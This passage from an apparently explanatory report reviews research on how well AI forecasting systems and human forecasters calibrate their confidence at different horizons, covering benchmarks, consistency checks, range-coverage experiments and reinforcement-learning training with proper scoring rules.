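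Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really data questions, and that few resemble the problems its clients bring. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get multiple attempts. This can create a false impression of skill, because the best of 20 equally good entries will typically look almost two standard errors better than it is.

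In its announcement, the institute acknowledged that the adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, that the rankings may shift as more questions settle, and that many of the margins of error overlap. It concluded that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

The most serious objection is that models may copy the market forecasts they are shown. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 answers repeated the market's figure exactly. Good Judgment says nobody has checked whether the newer leading systems do the same. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price forecasters saw, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came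 closest were Cassi's entry, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, at 0.017 better.

Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because an independent forecaster may reach the same number. Still, a system that relies heavily on the price adopts the crowd's confidence along with its knowledge. That confidence may be worth adopting, since the Metaculus crowd's confidence fell about as fast as its accuracy. But we learn little from the system's forecasts about whether it would lower its own confidence on a question that has no market, and most questions people ask about the distant future have none. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack search tools, did barely better than a forecaster who says 50% every time.

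The settled market questions are also an uneven sample. Of the 90 that the superforecasters answered, 57 had settled by August 2026. The other 33 presumably include most of those with distant deadlines. A question with a distant deadline is more likely to have settled by then if the event happened early.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. It says superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 over a correct forecast of 90%, while a wrong forecast of 100% worsens it by 0.19 over a wrong forecast of 90%. It therefore takes many such decisions to show whether the extra certainty was justified.

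The institute planned three changes for the fall of 2026: a new round with superforecasters, revised dataset questions, and questions answered with quantiles. Researchers could use the quantiles to form prediction intervals and measure their coverage at each of the eight dates. By early December, there was no sign of the new superforecaster round or the quantile questions. Researchers will have to wait until late 2027 to measure one-year accuracy, even for forecasts from a round in the fall of 2026.

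### Measuring confidence at each date

The main leaderboard pools the horizons, and Dominus sorts forecasts by market price. Nobody appears to have published calibration on ForecastBench separately for each date, although the forecasts and outcomes are public. The calculation is not difficult. It compares the actual Brier score with the score that forecasters would expect if their own probabilities were right, as with the PredictionBook data earlier. For a probability p and an outcome o of 0 or 1, the difference is

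(p − o)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(o − p)

Averaged over many questions, the difference is zero for a calibrated forecaster and positive for an overconfident one. If events given 90% happen 70% of the time, for example, it is (−0.8) × (−0.2) = 0.16. A researcher could proceed in four steps:

1. Select the dataset questions whose 7-day, 30-day, 90-day, 180-day and one-year outcomes are all known, so that every horizon has the same questions.
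2. Remove the forecasts of 50% that ForecastBench fills in when a model gives no answer, because they make a forecaster look less confident than it was.
3. Calculate the average difference at each horizon, and plot stated probabilities against how often the events happened. Do this separately for each type of question, since the right probability for a world record behaves differently from the right probability for a share index.
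4. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole questions with all their dates, because a price that has risen after 180 days will often still be higher after a year.

The human data would allow only a rough answer, because there are only about 105 superforecaster forecasts per horizon. If those forecasts were all 80% or 20% and the questions were independent, the test could detect that events given 80% happen only 72% of the time, but it could not detect a much smaller error. A model that had answered 250 dataset questions in each of ten rounds would have about 2,500 forecasts per horizon, enough to detect an error of about two points. Both tests would be less sensitive if the outcomes were related.

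### Prediction markets as a measure of difficulty

Prophet Arena, a live test, reports scores by the time left before an event settles. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) took 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport, and had models forecast each one at scheduled times before it settled. Every model received the same news reports and market prices, so differences between their scores reflect how they used the information, not how well they searched for it.

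Both the models and the market became more accurate as settlement approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but the market was the most accurate in the last few hours because traders responded faster to breaking news. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made in the last three hours from the overall scores.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
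|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

To separate a model's skill from the difficulty of the questions, Yang and colleagues use the market's score at each distance as a guide to how predictable the events were. If a model's score worsens from 0.12 a day ahead to 0.20 a week ahead, and the market's worsens from 0.10 to 0.21, most of the change in the model's score comes from the questions being harder to predict a week ahead.

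The market comparison still can't show whether a model is overconfident. Suppose that a week ahead, one model always gives its preferred outcome an 86% chance and is right 75% of the time, while another gives 72% and is right 72% of the time. The first is overconfident by 11 points and the second is perfectly calibrated, but both have Brier scores of 0.20 and beat a market that scores 0.21. The first model's excess confidence cancels out the advantage of being right slightly more often.

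The calibration errors in the table pool all forecasts made more than three hours ahead. Separate errors for each distance would settle the matter. Overall, the models were better calibrated than the market, perhaps partly because prices in little-traded contracts can be poor estimates of probability. These contracts may also explain why the market did worse far in advance. The test measures time back from settlement, so events that could settle at any moment introduce the bias described earlier. This effect should be small for sport, where the fixture list sets the date.

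### The same football match at three distances

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's World Cup. Each model gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss when the match's stage of the tournament opened, then again 24 hours and 2 hours before kickoff. The first forecast came up to about two weeks before the match. The models forecast every match at all three times, so the mix of matches can't distort the comparison between early and late forecasts.

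How far ahead the models forecast made very little difference to their scores. The Brier score is on its original scale of 0 to 2, where giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores 0.67. With web search, the models averaged 0.512 a day before the match, which was 0.005 better than when the stage opened. They improved by only another 0.002 in the last day. Without web search, their scores hardly changed, which makes sense because they had no new information after their training ended. Web access improved scores by 0.023, about three times the total change with distance.

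The models may still have adjusted as much as they should have, because most of what anyone can know about a match is how good the two teams are, and that is public weeks ahead. If every match had a favourite with the same chance of winning, and the other two outcomes were equally likely, an improvement from 0.517 to 0.510 would correspond to a calibrated forecaster raising the favourite's chance from about 65% to 66%. A model that gave the same forecast at all three times would then be miscalibrated by less than a percentage point.

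Schröder and colleagues averaged seven models' forecasts from 24 hours before kickoff and found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model with web search, scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. The seven models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.94, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

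The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The outcome they considered most likely happened 50% of the time when this rating was lowest and 73% of the time when it was highest, so they could tell hard matches from easy ones. A forecaster would need this ability to lower its confidence on distant questions, but the models had almost no opportunity to use it that way when forecasting football at a range of two weeks.

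Before the tournament, the same models also forecast the champion, the semifinalists, the group winners and the top scorer's team, up to about five weeks ahead. They made each forecast only once, so these forecasts can't show how confidence changed with the time remaining.

### Metaculus's tournaments for bots

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting systems ("bots") compete with ten professional forecasters whom it selects for their records on the site. It compares the median forecasts of the ten best bots and of the ten professionals. For a yes/no question, the bots' score is

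100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability of it)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means that they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 they had improved to −1.25, according to Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37. For the summer season, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26, again too close to zero to separate the two teams. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

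The near tie suggests that the leading bots, taken together, are probably not much more overconfident than skilled people on questions of this kind, because overconfident forecasts lose many points under this score. Suppose the professionals correctly say 90% on a set of questions and the bots say 99%. The bots gain 9.5 points each time the event happens and lose 230 each time it doesn't, for an average loss of 14 points per question. A team this overconfident throughout could tie with the professionals only by knowing much more than they do.

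Those questions have short horizons. In the spring season, Metaculus released questions between 7 January and 15 April, and they resolved between January and May. The longest possible horizon was therefore less than five months, and a question released in the last week could look only about six weeks ahead. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. If a third of those 99 looked more than two months ahead, the two teams could be compared on only 33 such questions, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

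Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) collects forecasts of political events in the United States by three commercial AI systems and the Metaculus community, along with expert forecasts for six of the events. Readers can sort the forecasts by horizon, but the collection has no accuracy scores yet. Anyone who scores it will have to recalculate the horizons, because the forecasts have different dates. Mantic, one of the AI systems, made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. For an event due on 30 September, Mantic was forecasting 106 days ahead and the Metaculus community 50.

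### A 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem

The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In November, a proof made with AI appeared for one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

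On its own, this miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. If an overconfident forecaster's 5% events really happen 20% of the time, the miss was four times as likely from that forecaster as from a calibrated one. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the forecasters were overconfident in this way should now think the chance is about 31%.

Even that is too much if we heard about the forecast only because it went wrong. Among 50 independent events that each have a true 5% chance, there is a 92% chance that at least one will happen, and people will write about that one. A fair test would count every event to which the same forecasters gave about 5%. Judging by this case alone would also wrongly favor someone who says 50% to everything, who would score 0.25 on it, compared with 0.90 for those who said 5% (lower is better).

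The miss is stronger evidence when considered with other forecasts on the same subject. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and participants in the existential risk tournament also underestimated it. But these errors are related, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

The miss also doesn't suggest that forecasters are too confident about distant events in particular. The deadline was at most about six months away, whereas the tournament's AI forecasts extended up to three years ahead. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress at both distances have trouble with the subject rather than the distance, and widening their uncertainty only for distant dates would not have helped them with the Riemann hypothesis.

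## Experiments that change only the date or the wording

Asking a model about the same event with several different deadlines shows whether it takes account of how far ahead it is forecasting. Checking the answers for logical consistency can expose some errors, but it misses the most likely one, giving nearly the same probability for every deadline. The most informative experiment so far had models forecast the same series of numbers at several horizons. When a series was growing fast but the growth could suddenly end, more capable models forecast the near future better and the distant future worse.

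### What logic can and cannot catch

A researcher can ask a model whether a country will hold a referendum by June and, in a separate session, whether it will hold one by December. The topic and the available evidence are the same, so only the extra six months should make the answers differ.

Any referendum held by June has also been held by December, so the probability for June cannot be higher than the probability for December. If a model gives 30% for June and 20% for December, the researcher knows that at least one answer is wrong without waiting for either date. Researchers need to ask about each deadline in a separate session because a model that sees both can make its answers consistent.

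However, a model that gives 30% for both dates passes this test, even though its answers imply that the referendum cannot happen between June and December. A model that gives 50% for every question also passes. The rule applies only to events that can happen at any time before a deadline. It does not apply to the chance that a share price is above $100 on a given day, which may rise or fall as the day moves further away.

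### Turning answers into hazard rates

To find out whether a model neglects the deadline, we can work out the hazard rate its answers imply for each period. If it gives a probability of p₁ for one deadline and p₂ for another n quarters later, then

implied chance per quarter = 1 − ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))^(1/n)

The table applies this to hypothetical answers from one model. For comparison, it also shows the right answers for the mixed group of events described earlier, half with a 9% chance per quarter and half with a 1% chance. Each implied chance covers the time since the previous deadline.

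| Deadline | Model's answer | Implied chance per quarter | Right answer for the mixed group | Implied chance per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 months | 18% | 3.5% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 1 year | 20% | 1.2% | 18% | 4.6% |
| 2 years | 25% | 1.6% | 30% | 4.1% |
| 5 years | 30% | 0.6% | 52% | 3.0% |

The model's answers rise with the deadline, so they are logically consistent. But they imply a 15% chance that the event happens this quarter and only a 0.6% chance in a typical quarter after the second year. In the mixed group, the chance per quarter falls only from 5% to 3%. If the event came from that group, the model's answer would be 10 points too high at three months, about right at one year and 22 points too low at five years. Its average answer over the five deadlines is 22%, close to the correct average of 23%, so pooling the deadlines would hide these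 errors.

A steep fall in probability from one quarter to the next is sometimes correct. If a parliament votes on a bill next month and will abandon it after a defeat, almost all of the chance that it passes is in the first quarter. A steep fall is more suspicious for events with no scheduled date, such as a large earthquake in a particular region.

Developers sometimes warn models about this error. A forecasting prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the example of a forecaster who says 40% for 12 months and might say 10% for 3 months. Dividing by four is a reasonable shortcut here, since a constant hazard rate gives 12%. Scaling in proportion to time fails for longer periods, because tripling the 12-month figure gives 120% for three years, while a constant hazard rate gives 78%.

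### Consistency checks on earlier models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about quantities that can move in only one direction. One question was how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The score for each of the 50 questions depends on the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the years, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the right order and −1 if they are in reverse:

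violation = (1 − ρ) / 2

Suppose the forecasts rise until 2036, but the 2040 forecast falls between those for 2025 and 2028. Then ρ is 0.4 and the violation is 0.3. GPT-3.5 had violations above 0.2 on 42% of the questions, and GPT-4 on 16%. The models gave only single best guesses, so the test could not show whether they would have given wider ranges for later years.

Rewording a question also changed the answers. For 12.5% of events, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 20 points between versions with the same meaning. Random variation explained less than a fifth of such differences.

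Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules of probability. None is specifically about dates, but the "consequence" rule covers them: if one event implies another, it cannot be the more likely of the two. The violation score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives a to the earlier deadline and a smaller probability, b, to the later one, the profit is

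−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Forecasts of 30% by June and 20% by December get a score of 0.013. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. A smaller gap is enough when the probabilities are low, so 6% and 2% also count, with a score of 0.011.

OpenAI's o1-mini broke the consequence rule in 27% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting sites and 18% of those built from news articles. GPT-4o broke it in 7% of pairs about events up to 2028, compared with 66% for a rule about conditional probabilities. The 7% figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o handles deadlines well, because a model whose answers barely change when the question changes will seldom put two answers far enough out of order to count as a violation.

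Consistency did predict accuracy, but the consequence rule was only a middling predictor among the ten rules. Across the models, its violations had a correlation of 0.51 with the Brier score on the site questions and 0.21 on the news questions, compared with 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional rule. Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues repeatedly adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 100%, its violations of the consequence rule fell from 10% to 3%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

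### Consistency in current models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave the probabilities that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, answering each question in a separate session. The measure of inconsistency is again a guaranteed betting profit. Here, a value of 0.01 means that someone could make all the answers consistent without changing any of them by more than one percentage point.

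The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.2 points and the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 20. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five or ten years away. Inconsistency was 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 points respectively, so it did not grow between two and ten years. It was about four times the next-day figure, but the long-range prompt also contained extra instructions, such as to assume that the company would survive. Even irrelevant wording can have an effect this large. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the next-day answers less consistent, and the most disruptive remarks increased inconsistency about tenfold.

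These long-range questions cannot show whether the model becomes less certain as it forecasts further ahead, because one day's return is about as uncertain ten years from now as it is two years from now. The total return over a whole period does become more uncertain as the period gets longer.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully consistent when it answered all 14 next-day questions in one prompt. This may explain why most models in Prophet Arena did very well on similar checks, in which Yang and colleagues compared a model's probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. People usually ask one question at a time, so results from separate sessions are more relevant to them.

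Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. For each question, another model wrote a chain of related events in which each implied the next. For example, winning an election by at least 5% of the vote implies winning by at least 1%. The probabilities should therefore never fall along the chain, but GPT-5.1's fell by an average of 1.9 points per step, counting correct steps as zero. If one step in five was wrong, the typical error was about 9 points. The same rule applies to a series of deadlines, but the published average doesn't separate dates from other kinds of chain.

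Correcting the inconsistencies had mixed effects on accuracy. Changing the probabilities by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers also made them consistent, but worsened the score by 4.0%. A small model trained to revise the forecasts using GPT-5.1's written reasoning improved the score by 9.3%. It was just as accurate when Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty for inconsistency from its training, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the penalty.

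### The same series at several horizons

An experiment in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of distance. The researchers paused simulated games of FreeCiv, in which computer players build rival empires, and gave language models a report on the state of the world. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at several later points in the same game, giving five values for each forecast, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The score adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it takes the whole distribution into account.

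More capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon, where the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67. At the longest horizon, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42, though the margin of error was wide (−0.72 to −0.02).

The difference came mainly from the 90th percentile. More capable models detected fast growth and raised their upper values to follow it, but hardly changed their lower ones. When a war or another shock ended the growth, the upper values were far too high. The ranges widened with distance, but upward, which was the wrong direction. Widening them further at both ends would have raised the upper values even more.

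To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When the simulated series instead grew in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. The problem therefore requires accelerating growth as well as a sudden fall.

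Real data showed the same reversal. Merrill and colleagues gave the models the first 12 weeks of each of 1,339 measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962. The correlation was 0.64 at two weeks, about zero at eight and −0.41 at twenty. Tests on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation also favoured less capable models, but Merrill and colleagues had chosen those series, unlike the measles seasons, because the trend broke, which penalises extrapolation. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

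These correlations show that yes/no questions can miss a failure at long horizons. In the FreeCiv games, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes/no questions even where their full distributions were worse. When the question is whether the treasury will exceed its current level, the score depends only on the probability given to an increase, so a forecast that allows for thousandfold growth gets no extra penalty. The correlations compare models with one another and don't show how often any model's range contained the outcome.

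Small changes in wording sometimes helped. Telling the models that the measles figures described a communicable disease moved the correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date improved more capable models' forecasts of COVID-19. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped somewhat with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

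Naming the series also did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend. The central forecast was about seven million times too high.

### Changing how a prompt asks for a range

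Qin and Andriushchenko varied the instructions in QuantSightBench, which tests the ranges that models give for 1,000 quantities in the news. When the prompt asked for a range without saying how confident to be, GPT-5.4's ranges contained 68.2% of outcomes. Asking for 90% confidence raised this to 75.3%, and raised Claude Opus 4.6's figure from 67.0% to 73.6%. The lower figures are not mistakes in themselves, because the first prompt set no target. But if forecast errors followed a normal distribution, asking for 90% widened GPT-5.4's ranges by only about 16%, and they would have had to widen by about 65% to contain 90% of outcomes.

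More reasoning helped some models. The table shows the coverage of 90% ranges when models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the improvement for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance variation. GPT-5.1 had the best coverage at every level of effort, but its coverage did not improve at the highest level.

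Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. At every level, all three models' ranges contained the true value less often than the target, and the shortfall grew as the target rose. If errors were normally distributed and the ranges were too narrow by a fixed proportion, the shortfall would shrink instead. Ranges at 70% of the right width, for example, would miss the 80% target by 17 points, the 90% target by 15 and the 95% target by 12. Either the models widen their ranges too little when asked for more confidence, or extreme outcomes are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

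A model that widens its ranges too little when asked for higher confidence might also widen them too little for later dates, but these experiments did not vary the date. Researchers could ask a model to forecast the same quantity one month, six months and two years ahead, and compare the widths of the ranges without waiting for the outcomes.

### Preferences about time are not forecasts

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline for the investment to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Leading models,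 including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

Some Claude models switched abruptly to the larger sum when the deadline reached ten years, which is the right point because the money arrives then. We can't infer from this whether their confidence in forecasts also changes abruptly at ten years, because both payments were certain and the models stated no probabilities. A model could make these choices correctly and still be 90% sure who will win an election ten years from now. Impatience can distort people's forecasts, as Hoga and Lehmann showed, but only when they benefit from an early score.

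The psychologist Don Moore designed a study that directly compares certainty in people and models. He posted the proposal, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026), in April on a site where researchers collect predictions of a study's results. The study would ask for a full distribution of possible values and measure its mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the values from their centre. A forecaster is too certain if this deviation is smaller than that of the true distribution.

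The posted summary doesn't mention forecast horizons, but the measure would suit them. For a price that moves by 2% a month, the true deviation is 1.6% after one month and 5.5% after twelve. Someone who stated 1.6% at both horizons would be much too certain about the price at twelve months.

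## Training and statistical correction of overconfidence

Training a language model on the outcomes of past events improves its calibration on yes/no questions, and in one study it cut the calibration error by more than half. But the training questions looked at most 90 days ahead in the studies that state their horizons, and the calibration figures combine all horizons. Adjusting a model's stated probabilities afterwards also helps. However, the best-documented adjustment moves probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, whereas the ranges models give need to be wider.

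### How a model learns from outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the basic method, which has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a past date and collect news published up to then.
2. A program uses this news to write a yes/no question about an event that was still undecided on that date.
3. The model in training reads the news, reasons about the question and states a probability. It does this several times for each question.
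4. A separate model reads later news and determines whether the event happened.
5. A scoring rule grades each answer, and reinforcement learning changes the model so that the reasoning behind better-scoring answers becomes more likely.

The events all happened after the cutoff of the model's original training data, so it cannot have memorized the answers. As in retrospective tests, this limits how far ahead the model can be asked to forecast.

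To correct overconfidence, the reward has to be highest, on average, when the model states the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model earns 1 for a correct "yes" or "no" and 0 otherwise. If it always answers "yes", it earns 0.70 on average. If it answers "yes" 70% of the time, it earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of the token "Yes" towards 100%. If the model also writes down its confidence, it earns the same whether it writes 51% or 99%, so this reward does not correct overstated confidence.

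Rewarding the model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome has the same flaw. If an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.58, while stating 100% gives 0.70. With the Brier score as a penalty, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the honest answer of 70% is best.

Most of these studies use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The table shows the advantages under the Brier score when a model gives four different answers about an event with a 70% chance of happening.

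| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

If an event with a 70% probability happens, training on that outcome teaches the model to say 90%. A forecast of 70% scores better only over many similar questions. Forecasting 80% for such events worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01 per question compared with forecasting 70%, and it takes about 340 independent questions before this difference is twice its standard error.

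Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this randomness matters. He took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and drew a random outcome of 0 or 100 from it. He then trained a small model on the outcomes alone. The model did nearly as well in one run as a model trained on the true answers, but in another run it did little better than a model that had learned only the answer format.

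Levy instead uses prediction-market prices as the correct answers. This would allow training on questions that won't resolve for several years, because their prices are available today. But the model then learns the market's confidence, including any overconfidence about distant events. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, and its forecasts came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. That result measures agreement with the market, so it can't show whether the model was well calibrated at any horizon.

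### Calibration before and after training

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 written by a program, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and each only once, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on only 5,120 questions. They rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, known as the logarithmic score.

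| Model and test questions | Calibration error before | After | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 written by a program | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.179 |

Qwen3-32B had a lot of room for improvement, since before training it did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. But neither a bigger model nor repeated sampling achieved the same result as training. Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, had calibration errors of 0.170 on the program's questions and 0.191 on those from Metaculus. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained Qwen3-32B made its calibration slightly worse.

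The trained DeepSeek model was better calibrated than OpenAI's o1 (calibration error 0.093) but less well calibrated than Polymarket's prices (0.043). A variant that took the median of seven answers had a slightly better Brier score, 0.190, and a calibration error of 0.062. The margin of error on that calibration figure ran from 0.041 to 0.082, so differences of one or two hundredths between these systems may be due to chance.

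Neither study gives results by horizon, although both included a range of horizons. *Future-as-Label* mixed horizons from days to several weeks in each batch of training questions. For each Polymarket question, Turtel and colleagues chose a random forecast date between the market's opening and scheduled close. They kept a test question only if its scheduled closing date had passed, which avoids favouring events that happened early. They describe no such filter for the training questions, so the model may have learned to predict "yes" too often when the deadline is far away.

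### Questions without a list of possible answers

Yes/no questions are a crude way to teach reasoning, because bad reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead ask questions such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gives a name and the probability, q, that it is correct. The score is

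1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right, and −q² if it is wrong

so higher is better, and a model that states 0% scores zero whatever name it gives. If the name has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27.

If the model states honest probabilities, its average score is the square of the chance that the name is right. The score therefore rewards finding better answers to hard questions only slightly. Finding a name with a 10% chance instead of a 5% chance raises the average score by only 0.0075, whereas it would raise the average reward for correctness by 0.05. Chandak and colleagues found that the score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions and that rewarding correctness alone harmed calibration, so they combined the two. If the two rewards are added, stating the honest probability still earns the highest average total, because the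 reward for correctness doesn't depend on the stated probability.

Chandak and colleagues produced the training questions from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote three questions per article, and another discarded those that were unclear or already answered. Further filtering left 52,183 questions. The second model also removed hints about the answers. When the researchers skipped this step, training made forecasts worse.

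Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August. They report that it became about as well calibrated as much larger commercial models, and that the improvement carried over to tests outside forecasting. To prevent leakage, they gave it only articles published at least a month before each question's settlement date. Because this gap is fixed, the test doesn't compare near and far horizons. The model's long-range forecasts also became more consistent with one another, but a model can pass consistency checks while giving nearly the same probability for every deadline.

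### Five scoring rules compared

Reporting honest probabilities maximizes expected reward under any strictly proper scoring rule, but limited training with two such rules can still produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times with the same data and settings but a different reward each time. They used 8,041 yes/no questions with horizons from 7 to 90 days and kept 965 for testing. The model answered each test question five times.

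In the table, p is the stated probability, and the formulas give the reward when the event happens. When it doesn't happen, 1 − p replaces p in the first three formulas. The two beta rewards add up penalties across the probability scale, weighting some parts more than others.

| Reward | Formula or emphasis | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.186 | 0.110 |
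| Logarithmic | ln p | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −(1 − p)² | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, and four of them cut the calibration error by about half or more. The exception was Beta(8,8), which gives a probability of 50% almost 1,300 times as much weight as one of 10%. Because only 28.5% of the test events happened, many of the correct probabilities were low, and the model learned little about those from this reward.

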